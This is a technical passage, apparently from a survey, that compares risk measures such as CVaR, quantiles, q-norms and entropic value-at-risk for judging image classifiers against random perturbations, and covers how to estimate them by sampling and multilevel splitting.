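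CVaR also gives tighter bounds on the failure rate than the q-norm. If CVaR at ρ is below 0.69, the quantile is too, so at least a share 1 − ρ of perturbations are classified correctly. The smallest ρ that meets this condition is 4.5% for A and 2.0% for B. The best bounds from the q-norm were 14% and 12%, and the true probabilities of a loss above 0.69 are 1.1% and 1%.

### Entropic value-at-risk

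The exponential φ(z) = e^z also belongs to the family. With it the test becomes the Chernoff bound, and the smallest u that passes is the entropic value-at-risk:

EVaR(ρ) = minimum over t > 0 of { (1/t) × log(E[e^(tL)]/ρ) }

Entropic value-at-risk is the tilted mean T(t) plus log(1/ρ)/t, minimized over t. It is never below CVaR, because e^z is never below (1 + z)₊. At ρ = 0.05, A has an entropic value-at-risk of 4.34 and a CVaR of 0.64, while B has 0.86 and 0.52. B has the lower entropic value-at-risk at every ρ below about 0.89, so the same ρ is a much stricter setting for this score than for the other two.

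*PRASS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains image networks to minimize entropic value-at-risk. During training, it also adjusts the parameters of a Gaussian perturbation distribution to raise the score, then trains the network on perturbations drawn from that distribution. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods, classes both this approach and training with CVaR as "risk-based training".

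Zhang and colleagues prefer entropic value-at-risk because it takes every perturbation into account, whereas CVaR depends only on the tail. But entropic value-at-risk can still be less sensitive to ordinary losses than CVaR, depending on ρ. At ρ = 0.01, raising A's ordinary loss from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves its CVaR at 2.6 and adds about 0.02 to its entropic value-at-risk of 6.03. At ρ = 0.05, the same change adds 0.08 to CVaR and only about 0.04 to entropic value-at-risk, because the worst 5% already includes many ordinary perturbations and the exponential in entropic value-at-risk gives most of the weight to the loss of 8.

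The index is also inconsistent in the *PRASS* formulas, which divide by the small tolerance γ in one place and by 1 − γ in another. For γ = 0.01, dividing by γ gives an entropic value-at-risk of 6.03 for A and 1 for B, while dividing by 1 − γ gives 0.19 for A and 0.42 for B. Only division by γ gives an upper bound on the quantile at tail mass γ.

### Reweighting the perturbations

CVaR, the q-norm and entropic value-at-risk each equal the highest mean loss that an adversary can achieve by changing the weights of the perturbations within some limit. The quantile has no such form. An adversary who leaves the weights alone already achieves the plain mean, and A's quantile at ρ = 0.05 is lower than its mean. For CVaR, the adversary may make any perturbation up to 1/ρ times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to one:

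C(ρ) = maximum of E[wL], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ and E[w] = 1

This follows from the minimization formula. For any allowed weights and any threshold a, E[wL] is at most a + E[w(L − a)₊], which is at most a + E[(L − a)₊]/ρ. So no weights can give a mean loss above CVaR. An adversary reaches CVaR by putting the maximum weight on the worst share ρ and none elsewhere. At ρ = 0.05 the maximum weight is 20. For A, this raises the probability of the loss of 8 from 0.1% to 2% and that of the loss of 2 from 1% to 20%, and the remaining 78% is on the loss of 0.1. The mean is 0.16 + 0.4 + 0.078 = 0.638.

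The q-norm has a similar formula, which comes from Hölder's inequality. For q > 1, let r be the number with 1/q + 1/r = 1. Then

S(q) = maximum of E[wL], where w ≥ 0 and E[w^r] ≤ 1

No single weight is capped, but large weights use up the budget quickly. The best weights are proportional to L^(q−1). Unless the loss is constant, their mean is below 1, so the reweighted probabilities do not form a probability distribution. For A at q = 2, they sum to 0.38.

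Entropic value-at-risk also sets a fixed limit on how far the adversary can change the weights. The new weights must form a probability distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original one is at most log(1/ρ), or about 3 at ρ = 0.05. The tilted mean instead penalizes the adversary for each unit of divergence. A weight cap of 1/ρ keeps the divergence within log(1/ρ), so this adversary can choose any weights that the CVaR adversary can.

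| Loss of A | Probability | Weight, CVaR (ρ = 0.05) | Weight, q-norm (q = 2) | Weight, EVaR (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 20 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 20 | 24 | 530 |

CVaR gives the losses of 2 and 8 the same weight, while the q-norm and entropic value-at-risk give the larger loss more weight. The contrast is greater for very rare failures. Suppose a classifier has a loss of M at one perturbation in a million and zero elsewhere. Its CVaR at ρ = 0.01 is 0.0001 × M, its q-norm at q = 10 is 0.25 × M, and its entropic value-at-risk at ρ = 0.01 is 0.38 × M. CVaR and the quantile therefore suit a person who considers one failure in a million negligible. The q-norm and entropic value-at-risk also depend heavily on events that a few hundred random draws would almost certainly miss.

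### The endpoints

At ρ = 1, CVaR averages over all perturbations and equals the mean. As ρ falls to zero, CVaR rises to the essential supremum, so it covers the same range as the q-norm for q from 1 to infinity. CVaR changes continuously with ρ, whereas the quantile for A jumps from 0.1 to 2 as ρ drops below 0.011.

The quantile has the same upper end, but its lower end is the smallest loss, up to sets of probability zero. At ρ = 1/2 it is the median loss, which can differ from the average loss even when the perturbation distribution is symmetric. Robey and colleagues say the two are equal in that case because the perturbation's mean and median coincide, but they confuse the distribution of the perturbation with the distribution of the loss. A's loss has a median of 0.1 and a mean of 0.127, whether or not the noise is symmetric. Symmetric noise would be enough if the loss were linear in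 the perturbation, but cross-entropy is not.

The log-linear q-norm example shows how far apart the two can be. Its clean loss was 0.0005 and its worst-case loss was 11. The noise was symmetric and either moved each of the 3,072 coordinates independently or moved them all together by one shared random shift.

| Score | Independent noise | Shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile, ρ = 0.5 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |
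| Mean | 0.00050 | 0.55 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 0.00059 | 4.1 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | 0.00062 | 7.0 |
| Essential supremum | 11 | 11 |

The mean is about 1,100 times the median under the shared shift, but the two differ by less than 1% under independent noise. Robey and colleagues' claim can therefore be a good approximation for the noise they use.

In both columns the median equals the clean loss. This holds whenever the loss is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the coordinates, because symmetric noise is then as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. Robey and colleagues' theorem about linear classifiers agrees better with this result than with their remark. For two classes with Gaussian data, the best linear classifier by the zero-one quantile at ρ = 1/2 has the best clean accuracy. In this special case the quantile runs from the clean loss to the worst case and bypasses the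 mean.

The paper also defines its training problem at ρ = 1 as the average over perturbations. This is a convention and doesn't follow from its definition of the quantile, which at ρ = 1 gives the smallest loss. The paper states that the quantile and CVaR are equal at ρ = 1, but for A the quantile is 0.1 and the CVaR is 0.127.

The upper end is hard to approach in practice. Under independent noise, the one-in-a-million quantile is only about 0.0008, and covering half of the worst-case rise in log loss would take a ρ below 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. Under the shared shift, ρ = 0.05 covers 90% of that rise. Robey and colleagues objected that q has no clear relationship to robustness. Their ρ has a clear meaning as a share of perturbations, but how close a given ρ comes to the worst case depends on the noise just as much as it does for q.

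### What the scores leave out

The quantile does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If A's largest loss were 800 instead of 8, its quantile would still be 0.1 at ρ = 0.05 and 2 at ρ = 0.01, but its CVaR at ρ = 0.05 would rise from 0.64 to 16.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev regard this as a very serious shortcoming of the quantile, because it cannot distinguish losses slightly worse than the threshold from overwhelming ones. This doesn't matter with the zero-one loss, where all errors are equally bad, but with cross-entropy a loss of 800 means that the network was extremely confident in a wrong label, which matters if people act on its confidence.

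Neither score depends on how losses below the quantile are distributed. At ρ = 0.01, A's ordinary loss could rise from 0.1 to 1.5 without changing its quantile of 2 or its CVaR of 2.6. The network would then assign the correct label a probability of only 22% at 98.9% of perturbations. A report of either score at a small ρ should therefore include the mean or the clean accuracy.

The clean input has probability zero under continuous noise, so it does not affect either score. If a classifier gets the clean image wrong but nearly all of its perturbations right, the zero-one quantile can therefore still be 0. *It begins with a boundary* looked for such cases among the CIFAR-10 images that a CVaR-trained network misclassified, drawing 100 perturbations of each. The network misclassified all 100 perturbations for the vast majority of these images, but for some it classified nearly all of them correctly.

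The same paper proposes using the larger of the clean loss and the quantile, or the larger of the clean loss and CVaR. This also adds an endpoint that the original scores lack. For the zero-one loss, the CVaR term is the smaller of p/ρ and 1, which is also defined for ρ above 1. As ρ grows, this term approaches zero, so the score approaches the clean loss. Without the clean loss in the formula, the score would approach zero.

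### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner and colleagues listed four properties that a reasonable measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For classifiers they are as follows:

- If one classifier's loss is at least as high as another's at every perturbation, its score is at least as high.
- Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the score.
- Multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
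- The score of a sum of two losses is never more than the sum of their scores (subadditivity).

The q-norm fails the second requirement, and the tilted mean fails the third and fourth. The quantile meets the first three but not subadditivity. CVaR is coherent, as *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* explains, but the two shortcut definitions are not coherent for discrete losses. The adversary's weights give a quick proof that CVaR is coherent, because any score that is the highest mean loss over a fixed set of probability distributions meets all four requirements. Entropic value-at-risk is coherent for the same reason. The q-norm's weights add up to less than one, so adding a constant to the loss usually adds less than that constant to the score.

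Subadditivity matters in image classification when someone combines networks. Suppose two networks each give the correct label a probability of 90% at 96% of perturbations and 0.01% at the other 4%, and they never fail at the same perturbation. An ensemble that averages their probabilities gives the correct label 45% at 8% of perturbations and 90% at the rest.

| Score at ρ = 0.05 | Each network | Ensemble |
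|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| CVaR | 7.4 | 0.80 |

The ensemble has a much worse quantile than either network but a much better CVaR. Under a coherent score, such an ensemble is never worse than the average of its members, because its cross-entropy is at most the average of theirs at every perturbation, and the third and fourth requirements carry this over to the scores. But the quantile reflects a real drawback of the ensemble, which may predict the wrong label at up to 8% of perturbations, while each network fails at 4%. Someone who can tolerate errors at no more than 5% of perturbations may reasonably prefer a single network.

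For scoring one fixed classifier, then, the main reason to avoid the quantile is that it does not depend on the size of the largest losses; its lack of coherence matters less. Coherence helps more clearly in optimization. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that the quantile of a portfolio's loss can have many local minima as the holdings change, while CVaR is convex in the holdings if the loss is. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so in training only the search for the threshold a is still convex.

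## From one input to a test set

Researchers compare classifiers by averaging a score over the inputs of a test set. With the zero-one loss, two scores never rank classifiers in opposite orders at a single input, so any opposite rankings on a test set come from the averaging.

### Zero-one scores at a single input

Let p again be an input's failure probability. The zero-one loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so every score of this loss is a function of p.

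| Score | Formula | p = 0.01 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | p^(1/q) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Tilted mean, t = 1 | (1/t) × log(1 + p(e^t − 1)) | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.30 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 1 if p > ρ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | the smaller of p/ρ and 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Essential supremum | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

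None of these functions decreases as the failure probability p rises, so a classifier with a lower p than another at some input can't rank worse there, although the two may tie under some scores. Two classifiers tie under the quantile whenever their failure probabilities are on the same side of ρ, and under CVaR when both are at least ρ. Han and colleagues likewise describe adversarial robustness as an indicator of whether a classifier gives the expected label at less than 100% of perturbations.

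Cross-entropy, by contrast, takes many values, so the ranking of A and B, the two classifiers from the earlier tables, could reverse at a single input.

### How averaging changes the order

Suppose two classifiers, F and G, have the following failure probabilities on a test set of four inputs.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.05 |
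| q-norm, q = 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | 1 | 0.25 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Essential supremum | 1 | 0.25 |

F fails occasionally on every input, and G fails often on one. F has the lower mean loss, but G scores better under the q-norm from about q = 1.16 upward. At ρ = 0.05, F scores better under the quantile and G scores better under CVaR.

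G scores better under the q-norm because p^(1/q) rises steeply near zero and then flattens. At q = 2, raising an input's failure probability from 0 to 4% adds 0.20 to its score, while raising it from 4% to 20% adds only 0.25. For a given mean failure probability, the average score is therefore lowest when the failures are concentrated on a few inputs. CVaR has the same property. At q = 100, even a failure probability of one in a million gives a score of 0.87, so the average is close to the fraction of inputs with a non-negligible failure probability.

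F will make fewer errors if these inputs occur equally often, with random noise. G is the better choice if the classifier must be completely reliable on as many inputs as possible.

### Quantile accuracy

Robey and colleagues report the averaged zero-one quantile as an accuracy. Their quantile accuracy, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of test inputs whose failure probability is at most ρ, or one minus the averaged quantile. F has a quantile accuracy of 100% at ρ = 0.05 and 0% at ρ = 0.01, while G has 75% at both. (The formula in *It begins with a boundary* requires the probability of a correct prediction to exceed ρ instead of 1 − ρ. This must be a misprint, because the accuracies in the paper fall as ρ falls, and with the printed formula they would rise.)

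Quantile accuracy, as a function of ρ, is the cumulative distribution function of the failure probability over the test set. This curve determines every other zero-one score. The mean failure probability is the area above the curve between ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. The averaged CVaR at ρ is the mean of 1 − ProbAcc(r) for r from 0 to ρ. For F at ρ = 0.05, 1 − ProbAcc(r) is 1 up to r = 0.04 and 0 after that, so the averaged CVaR is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, as in the table.

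If one classifier's curve is never below another's, that classifier is at least as good by every score that never falls as p rises. F's and G's curves cross at ρ = 0.04, so different scores can rank them differently. Quantile accuracy at a single ρ cannot show a crossing, which is a good reason to report it at several values, as Robey and colleagues do with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

### Inputs misclassified before perturbation

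A classifier also gets some test inputs wrong without any perturbation, and there are three ways to treat them:

- Judge every input by its perturbed predictions alone, as Robey and colleagues do.
- Drop the misclassified inputs and compute the share among the rest, as *PRBench* does.
- Keep them in the test set and count them as failures.

The next table applies each treatment to two more invented classifiers, J and K, with 100 test inputs and ρ = 0.05.

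| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction right, p at most 0.05 | 80 | 68 |
| Clean prediction right, p above 0.05 | 8 | 2 |
| Clean prediction wrong, p at most 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean prediction wrong, p above 0.05 | 10 | 30 |
| Quantile accuracy, perturbed predictions alone | 82% | 68% |
| Quantile accuracy, misclassified inputs dropped | 91% | 97% |
| Quantile accuracy, misclassified inputs as failures | 80% | 68% |

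Dropping the misclassified inputs ranks K first, although K reliably handles 12 fewer inputs than J. Multiplying the accuracy on the remaining inputs by the clean accuracy (88% for J and 70% for K) gives the accuracy with misclassified inputs counted as failures.

This choice is behind a dispute over published quantile accuracies. *PRBench* defends dropping misclassified inputs on the ground that a classifier that keeps its wrong label under perturbation is only "robustly wrong". That is true, but Robey and colleagues compare the perturbed predictions with the correct label, so such an input already counts as a failure, and dropping it raises the score. *PRBench* also quotes an earlier paper's claim that the robustness of a wrongly classified sample should be 0, which supports counting it as a failure.

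Dropping the inputs that a classifier gets wrong when clean is a legitimate way to measure how often a correct prediction survives noise, but it tests each classifier on a different set of inputs. K's 70 inputs are probably easier on average than J's 88. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) warns that average robustness depends on how many test inputs lie close to the decision boundary, and that a measured difference between classifiers is weak evidence if the test set has too many easy or hard inputs. Testing both classifiers only on inputs that both get right when clean would at least give them the same set.

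The first and third treatments differ only on inputs that a classifier gets wrong when clean but right under nearly all perturbations. These were rare among the CIFAR-10 images that *It begins with a boundary* examined. But some networks do better with noise than without it. Robey and colleagues trained a network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, to resist the fast gradient sign method, a one-step gradient attack. It classified 80.69% of clean images correctly and 85.55% of randomly perturbed ones, so it must get at least 4.86% of the images wrong when clean but right under some of the noise.

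### The quantile risk and its correction

In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert and colleagues point out a theoretical flaw in the first treatment. The zero-one quantile can be 0 at a misclassified input, so a classifier can minimize the average quantile, which they call a risk, and still misclassify inputs.

Their example has two points in the plane, each making up half of the data. The left point has label 0 and the right point has label 1. The noise is uniform on a disc around each point, and the discs do not overlap. The classifier predicts 1 to the right of the midpoint and at the left data point itself, and 0 everywhere else. It therefore misclassifies half of the data. But a single point has zero area, so a random perturbation of the left point gets the correct label with probability one, and the risk is 0 for every ρ. If ρ is positive, a thin spike of the wrong label that reaches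 the left point has the same effect, as long as it covers at most a fraction ρ of the disc.

The corrected risk, which averages the larger of the clean loss and the quantile, is 1/2 in this example. For the zero-one loss, it equals the error rate when misclassified inputs count as failures.

Linear classifiers do not have this problem. If the noise is symmetric and a linear classifier misclassifies the clean input, it also misclassifies at least half of the perturbations, so the two risks are equal for any ρ below 1/2. The flaw can arise only if the boundary is curved or broken, so it did not show up in Robey and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers.

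Bungert and colleagues also write the corrected risk as the clean error rate plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but whose failure probability exceeds ρ. Only inputs near the decision boundary can contribute to the second term, so this term penalizes the boundary's length. They prove that, for smooth boundaries, the penalty divided by the noise radius tends to a weighted boundary length as the radius shrinks. But the weight is zero when the noise is uniform on a ball and ρ is at least 1/2. Near an almost flat boundary, a correctly classified input has at most about half of its perturbations on the wrong side, so the quantile never penalizes it. Replacing the quantile with CVaR restores the penalty.

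In experiments the correction made little difference. Bungert and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 with the larger of the clean loss and CVaR, and others with CVaR alone. At four settings of ρ, the two methods' clean accuracies differed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and neither was consistently ahead. The corrected method did not clearly reduce the number of images that a network misclassified when clean but mostly classified correctly under noise. They attribute this to their estimate of CVaR, which used only 20 random perturbations per image. Another reason may be that trained networks are not exact minimizers of the corrected risk, and the guarantee against such images covers only exact minimizers in the limit of small ρ.

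### Existence and interpolation

Every classifier has a score, but a best classifier may not exist if increasingly complicated classifiers keep lowering the risk. Bungert and colleagues prove that, for two classes, a best classifier exists among all measurable ones when the risk uses CVaR, with or without the correction. Their proof requires the score to be concave in p, which is true of CVaR but not of the quantile.

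For the quantile, they prove existence only among soft classifiers, which output a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. These include neural networks with bounded weights. To show the problem with hard labels, they take two points with different labels whose noise discs overlap, and set ρ to 0.9 times the overlap's share of a disc. A classifier can cut the overlap into stripes and give each class about half of it. Both failure probabilities are then below ρ, so the risk is zero however fine the stripes are. As the stripes get finer, the classifiers approach a limit that outputs 0.5 over the whole overlap. Rounding that value assigns the whole overlap to one class, and the other point's failure probability then exceeds ρ. The method of proof therefore doesn't work for hard labels, but the example does not show that a best classifier can fail to exist, because every striped classifier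 in it is optimal.

The results on interpolation concern CVaR. As ρ falls to zero, the lowest achievable risk tends to the lowest achievable adversarial risk. This holds with or without the correction, under mild conditions that uniform noise on a ball satisfies. Classifiers that reach this limit may still do poorly against an attacker. Suppose three points lie on a line, with 40%, 20% and 40% of the data and labels 0, 0 and 1. The middle point is within attacking distance of the first, and its noise interval overlaps that of the third. The lowest adversarial risk is 0.2, which a classifier achieves by protecting only the outer two points. Another classifier predicts 1 on the third point's interval and at the middle point itself, and 0 everywhere else. Its corrected risk is also 0.2 in the limit, because noise around the first point hits the middle point with probability zero. But an attacker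 can move the first point there, so the adversarial risk is 0.6.

Bungert and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the noise sometimes lands exactly on other data points within the perturbation range, for example when half of the perturbations are drawn from the data.

As ρ grows beyond 1, the minimizers of the corrected risk tend to those of the clean error rate. No value of ρ turns the uncorrected risk into the clean error rate, so Bungert and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected risk does not interpolate between standard and adversarial training.

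### Averaging the q-norm of the cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, the q-norm can be applied to a test set in two ways. Rice and colleagues compute a q-norm score for each input and average the scores, as does the restatement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. One could instead compute a joint score by averaging L^q over all inputs and perturbations and then taking the qth root. The two scores are equal at q = 1, and for larger q the joint score is at least as high, by Jensen's inequality. As q tends to infinity, the average of the separate scores tends to the average worst-case loss, while the joint score tends to the largest loss on any perturbed test input.

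Suppose 98% of inputs have a loss of 0.1 at every perturbation. The other 2% are fragile, with a loss of 20 at one perturbation in a thousand and 0.1 at the rest.

| q | Average of separate q-norms | Share from fragile inputs | Joint q-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 2.4% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 67% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 79% | 17.9 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 80% | 20 |

Even when each input is scored separately and the scores are averaged, the fragile 2% of inputs supply most of the total from q = 10 onward. The joint score is worse, because it barely depends on how many fragile inputs there are. If their share doubled to 4%, the average at q = 100 would rise from 0.47 to 0.84, but the joint score would rise only from 17.9 to 18.1. A single mislabeled image among 10,000, with a loss of 20 with or without perturbation, would by itself push the joint score at q = 100 to 18.2 but add only 0.002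 to the average.

CVaR has a similar problem if one pools the losses of all inputs and averages the worst 5%. If a classifier gets 10% of clean images wrong, perturbations of those images could make up the entire 5%, and the score would then hardly depend on the other images. Robey and colleagues avoid this by computing CVaR separately for each input and averaging the results.

### The scale of the logits

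Logits are the numbers a network feeds into the softmax function. Multiplying them all by the same positive constant changes the probabilities and the cross-entropy but not the predictions, so every zero-one score stays the same.

In an example two-class problem, the loss at margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). A confident classifier has a margin of 3 at 99% of perturbations and −3 at the other 1%. A cautious classifier has a margin of 1 at 95% of perturbations and −1 at the other 5%.

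| Classifier | Failure probability | Mean | q-norm, q = 10 | CVaR, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, logits divided by 3 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Confident | 1% | 0.079 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| Confident, logits multiplied by 3 | 1% | 0.090 | 5.68 | 1.80 |
| Cautious | 5% | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.31 |

The cautious classifier has a better q-norm than the confident one, although it fails five times as often. Dividing the confident classifier's logits by 3 reverses this order. The confident classifier has the better CVaR at first, but does worse when its logits are multiplied by 3. Its quantile at ρ = 0.05 moves in the opposite direction, falling from 0.31 in the first row to 0.0001 in the third, because the quantile depends on the ordinary losses.

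The mean is lowest when the classifier gives its predicted label 99% probability, which matches how often that label is right. The q-norm at q = 10 is lowest when the classifier gives it only about 58%, so a large q rewards a classifier for understating its confidence.

The effect can be large in real networks. With ten classes, shrinking the logits almost to zero brings every loss close to log 10, or 2.3. Rice and colleagues measured an average loss of 18.1 under attack for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and this rescaling would cut it to about 2.3 without correcting a single error. Ranking classifiers by cross-entropy therefore partly ranks them by confidence. Choosing each classifier's logit scale by the same rule, such as the lowest mean loss on separate clean data, would make the comparison fairer. Reporting the failure probability alongside the score would show whether a lower loss comes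 with fewer errors.

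## Estimating scores by random sampling and splitting

The scores of A and B came from known probabilities. For a real network, nobody knows the distribution of the perturbation loss, so researchers must estimate the scores. Plain sampling draws n independent perturbations of an input, runs the network on each, and treats the n losses as if they were the whole distribution.

| Score | Estimate from n draws |
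|---|---|
| Mean | average of the losses |
| q-norm | q-th root of the average of their q-th powers |
| Tilted mean | logarithm of the average of e^(tL), divided by t |
| Quantile | the loss that ranks ρn + 1 from the top (rounded down) |
| CVaR | average of the ρn largest losses, if ρn is a whole number |
| Essential supremum | the largest loss |
| Failure probability | share of draws that the network misclassifies |

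### Why the q-norm estimate is too low

The estimates of the mean and the failure probability are right on average, but the q-norm estimate is too low on average for every q above 1 because the q-th root is concave. The average of L^q over the draws has expectation E[L^q], so by Jensen's inequality the expected root is at most the root of E[L^q], which is S(q). The logarithm in the tilted mean, for positive t, and the minimum over thresholds in the CVaR formula also make those estimates too low on average.

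For A, whose loss is 8 at one perturbation in a thousand, the error can be large. A sample of 500 draws misses that loss with probability 0.999^500 = 0.61. The largest loss in the sample is then almost always 2, and the estimate at q = 100 is about 1.9. If one draw has the loss of 8, the estimate is 7.5, which is also the true score. The estimates average about 4.1 over many samples, but no single estimate is close to that. Samples that miss the loss of 8 give similar estimates, so a small spread between repeated estimates doesn't show that they are accurate.

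At large q the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest loss drawn. With n draws, it lies between n^(−1/q) times that loss and the loss itself, and n^(−1/q) is 0.94 for 500 draws and q = 100. Estimates at q = 100 and q = 1,000 from the same 500 draws therefore differ by at most about 6%, however far apart the true scores are. In the log-linear example with independent noise, even a million draws would give about 0.0008 at q = 1,000, where the true score is 0.035. Path sampling is meant to avoid this problem.

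Sampling error can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. At q = 2, A's true score is lower than B's (0.34 against 0.41), but a single loss of 8 among 500 draws usually pushes A's estimate above B's. With 500 draws for each classifier, B gets the lower estimate about 30% of the time. At q = 3, A's true score is twice B's, but about 27% of the time A's sample contains no loss of 8 and its estimate falls below B's. Averaging over a large test set removes the scatter but leaves the bias, which is worst for classifiers whose largest losses are rarest.

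### Error margins for quantiles and CVaR

An error margin for an estimated quantile requires no assumption about the size of the losses. If the loss is continuous, each draw exceeds the true quantile with probability ρ, so the number of draws above it follows a binomial distribution. With 1,000 draws and ρ = 0.05, this number is between 37 and 64 with probability about 96%. The true quantile therefore lies between the 65th and the 37th largest loss with the same probability.

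A 95% upper confidence limit on the quantile requires at least about 3/ρ draws, because a smaller sample has more than a 5% chance of lying entirely below the quantile. This is 59 draws at ρ = 0.05, 299 at 0.01 and 2,995 at 0.001.

CVaR is harder because it depends on the size of the very worst losses, including any that the sample missed. An upper limit is only possible if the loss has a known maximum, and cross-entropy has none unless someone caps it. Thomas and Learned-Miller published such a limit in 2019. It uses the fact that CVaR is an average of quantiles:

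C(ρ) = (1/ρ) × ∫ V(r) dr, for r from 0 to ρ

The integral printed in their paper is over the wrong end of the distribution, as Thomas (2020) acknowledges in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. For A at ρ = 0.05, the printed version would average the least damaging 5% of perturbations and give 0.1 instead of 0.64.

With 95% confidence, the true share of perturbations above a given loss exceeds the share of draws above it by at most s = √(log(20)/(2n)), for all losses at once. To compute the upper limit, we therefore assume that an unseen share s of perturbations has the maximum loss, and fill the rest of the tail with the largest draws. For the next table, we cap the loss at 8 and assume that the draws match A's probabilities exactly.

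| Draws | s | Upper limit on A's CVaR at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| True value | | 0.64 |

The limit equals the cap until s falls below ρ, which takes about 600 draws at ρ = 0.05, 15,000 at 0.01 and 1.5 million at 0.001. Thomas notes that the width of an older limit by Brown grows as 1/√ρ, compared with 1/ρ for the newer one. Keeping the same width when ρ drops from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore takes 50 times as many draws with Brown's limit and 2,500 times as many with the newer one. But Brown's limit also requires a continuous loss, and neither limit is always tighter.

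### Testing an input against a threshold

Quantile accuracy requires only a yes or no for each input: is its failure probability at most ρ? With ρ = 0.01 and 100 draws, an input passes if the network misclassifies at most one draw. An input whose true failure probability is 2% should fail, but it passes with probability

0.98^100 + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99 = 0.13 + 0.27 = 0.40

Conversely, an input with a failure probability of 0.5% should pass but fails the test 9% of the time. With 1,000 draws, both error rates drop to about 1%.

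These errors don't cancel over a test set. Suppose one network never fails on 70% of inputs, fails on 2% of perturbations for another 20%, and fails on half of perturbations for the last 10%. A second network never fails on 75% of inputs and fails on half of perturbations for the rest. Their true quantile accuracies at ρ = 0.01 are 70% and 75%, but with 100 draws per input, the expected estimates are 78% and 75%, which rank the first network higher. Adding test inputs would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

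A stricter rule is to pass an input only if the network classifies all of 299 draws correctly, which shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. But if an input's failure probability is 0.5%, this rule still rejects it more than 75% of the time.

Formal verifiers address the same yes-or-no question by analyzing the network itself. *BaB-prob* (2025) repeatedly splits the problem into subproblems according to the values inside the network. It matched the known answers on two toy networks, where two older verifiers left some cases undecided. It still approximates the probabilities by sampling, so its verdicts hold only with a stated confidence.

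### The cost of rare failures

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, measure the relative error of an estimate, which is its standard deviation divided by the failure probability p. For n plain random draws, this is √((1 − p)/(pn)). Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million when p is one in a million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineering models.

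Han and colleagues found that plain sampling needed around 10,000 draws per image to converge for small image networks, and they cite other work that used 100,000. By the formula, 10,000 draws give a relative error of 10% when the failure probability is 1%. If the failure probability is one in a million, 99% of samples of that size would contain no failures.

Their own alternative is to replace the network near the input with a linear one. For two classes and Gaussian noise, the probability of keeping the label is the normal distribution function evaluated at the margin divided by the product of σ and the length of the margin's gradient. With more classes, noise can cross several boundaries at once, so adding the separate probabilities would count some perturbations twice. They therefore evaluate a joint normal distribution with one dimension for each wrong class, which for CIFAR-10 means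 nine dimensions instead of the input's 3,072. The approximation gets worse as the noise grows or the network's output curves more.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate small failure probabilities with adaptive multilevel splitting, which goes back to work on particle physics in 1951. The idea is to reach a rare event through a series of events that are each fairly common. Their measure of damage is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the label predicted for the clean input, so a perturbation changes the label when this difference reaches zero. The method works as follows:

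1. Draw a population of N perturbations, say 10,000, from the perturbation distribution.
2. Find the level that the most damaging tenth of the population reaches, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N perturbations again.
4. Move each copy by M steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that settles into a chosen distribution. For uniform noise, each step proposes a small random change and accepts it if the perturbation stays in the box and above the level.
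5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares.

If each of the first five rounds keeps a tenth of the population and 30% reaches zero in the sixth, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Splitting needs the moves because without them the population would soon consist of copies of a few perturbations. It also needs a measure of damage that varies continuously. With the zero-one loss, nearly all perturbations would tie at 0, leaving no intermediate levels. A's loss has the same problem, since 98.9% of its perturbations tie at 0.1.

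If a network never fails on an input, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, such as e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹), and report zero.

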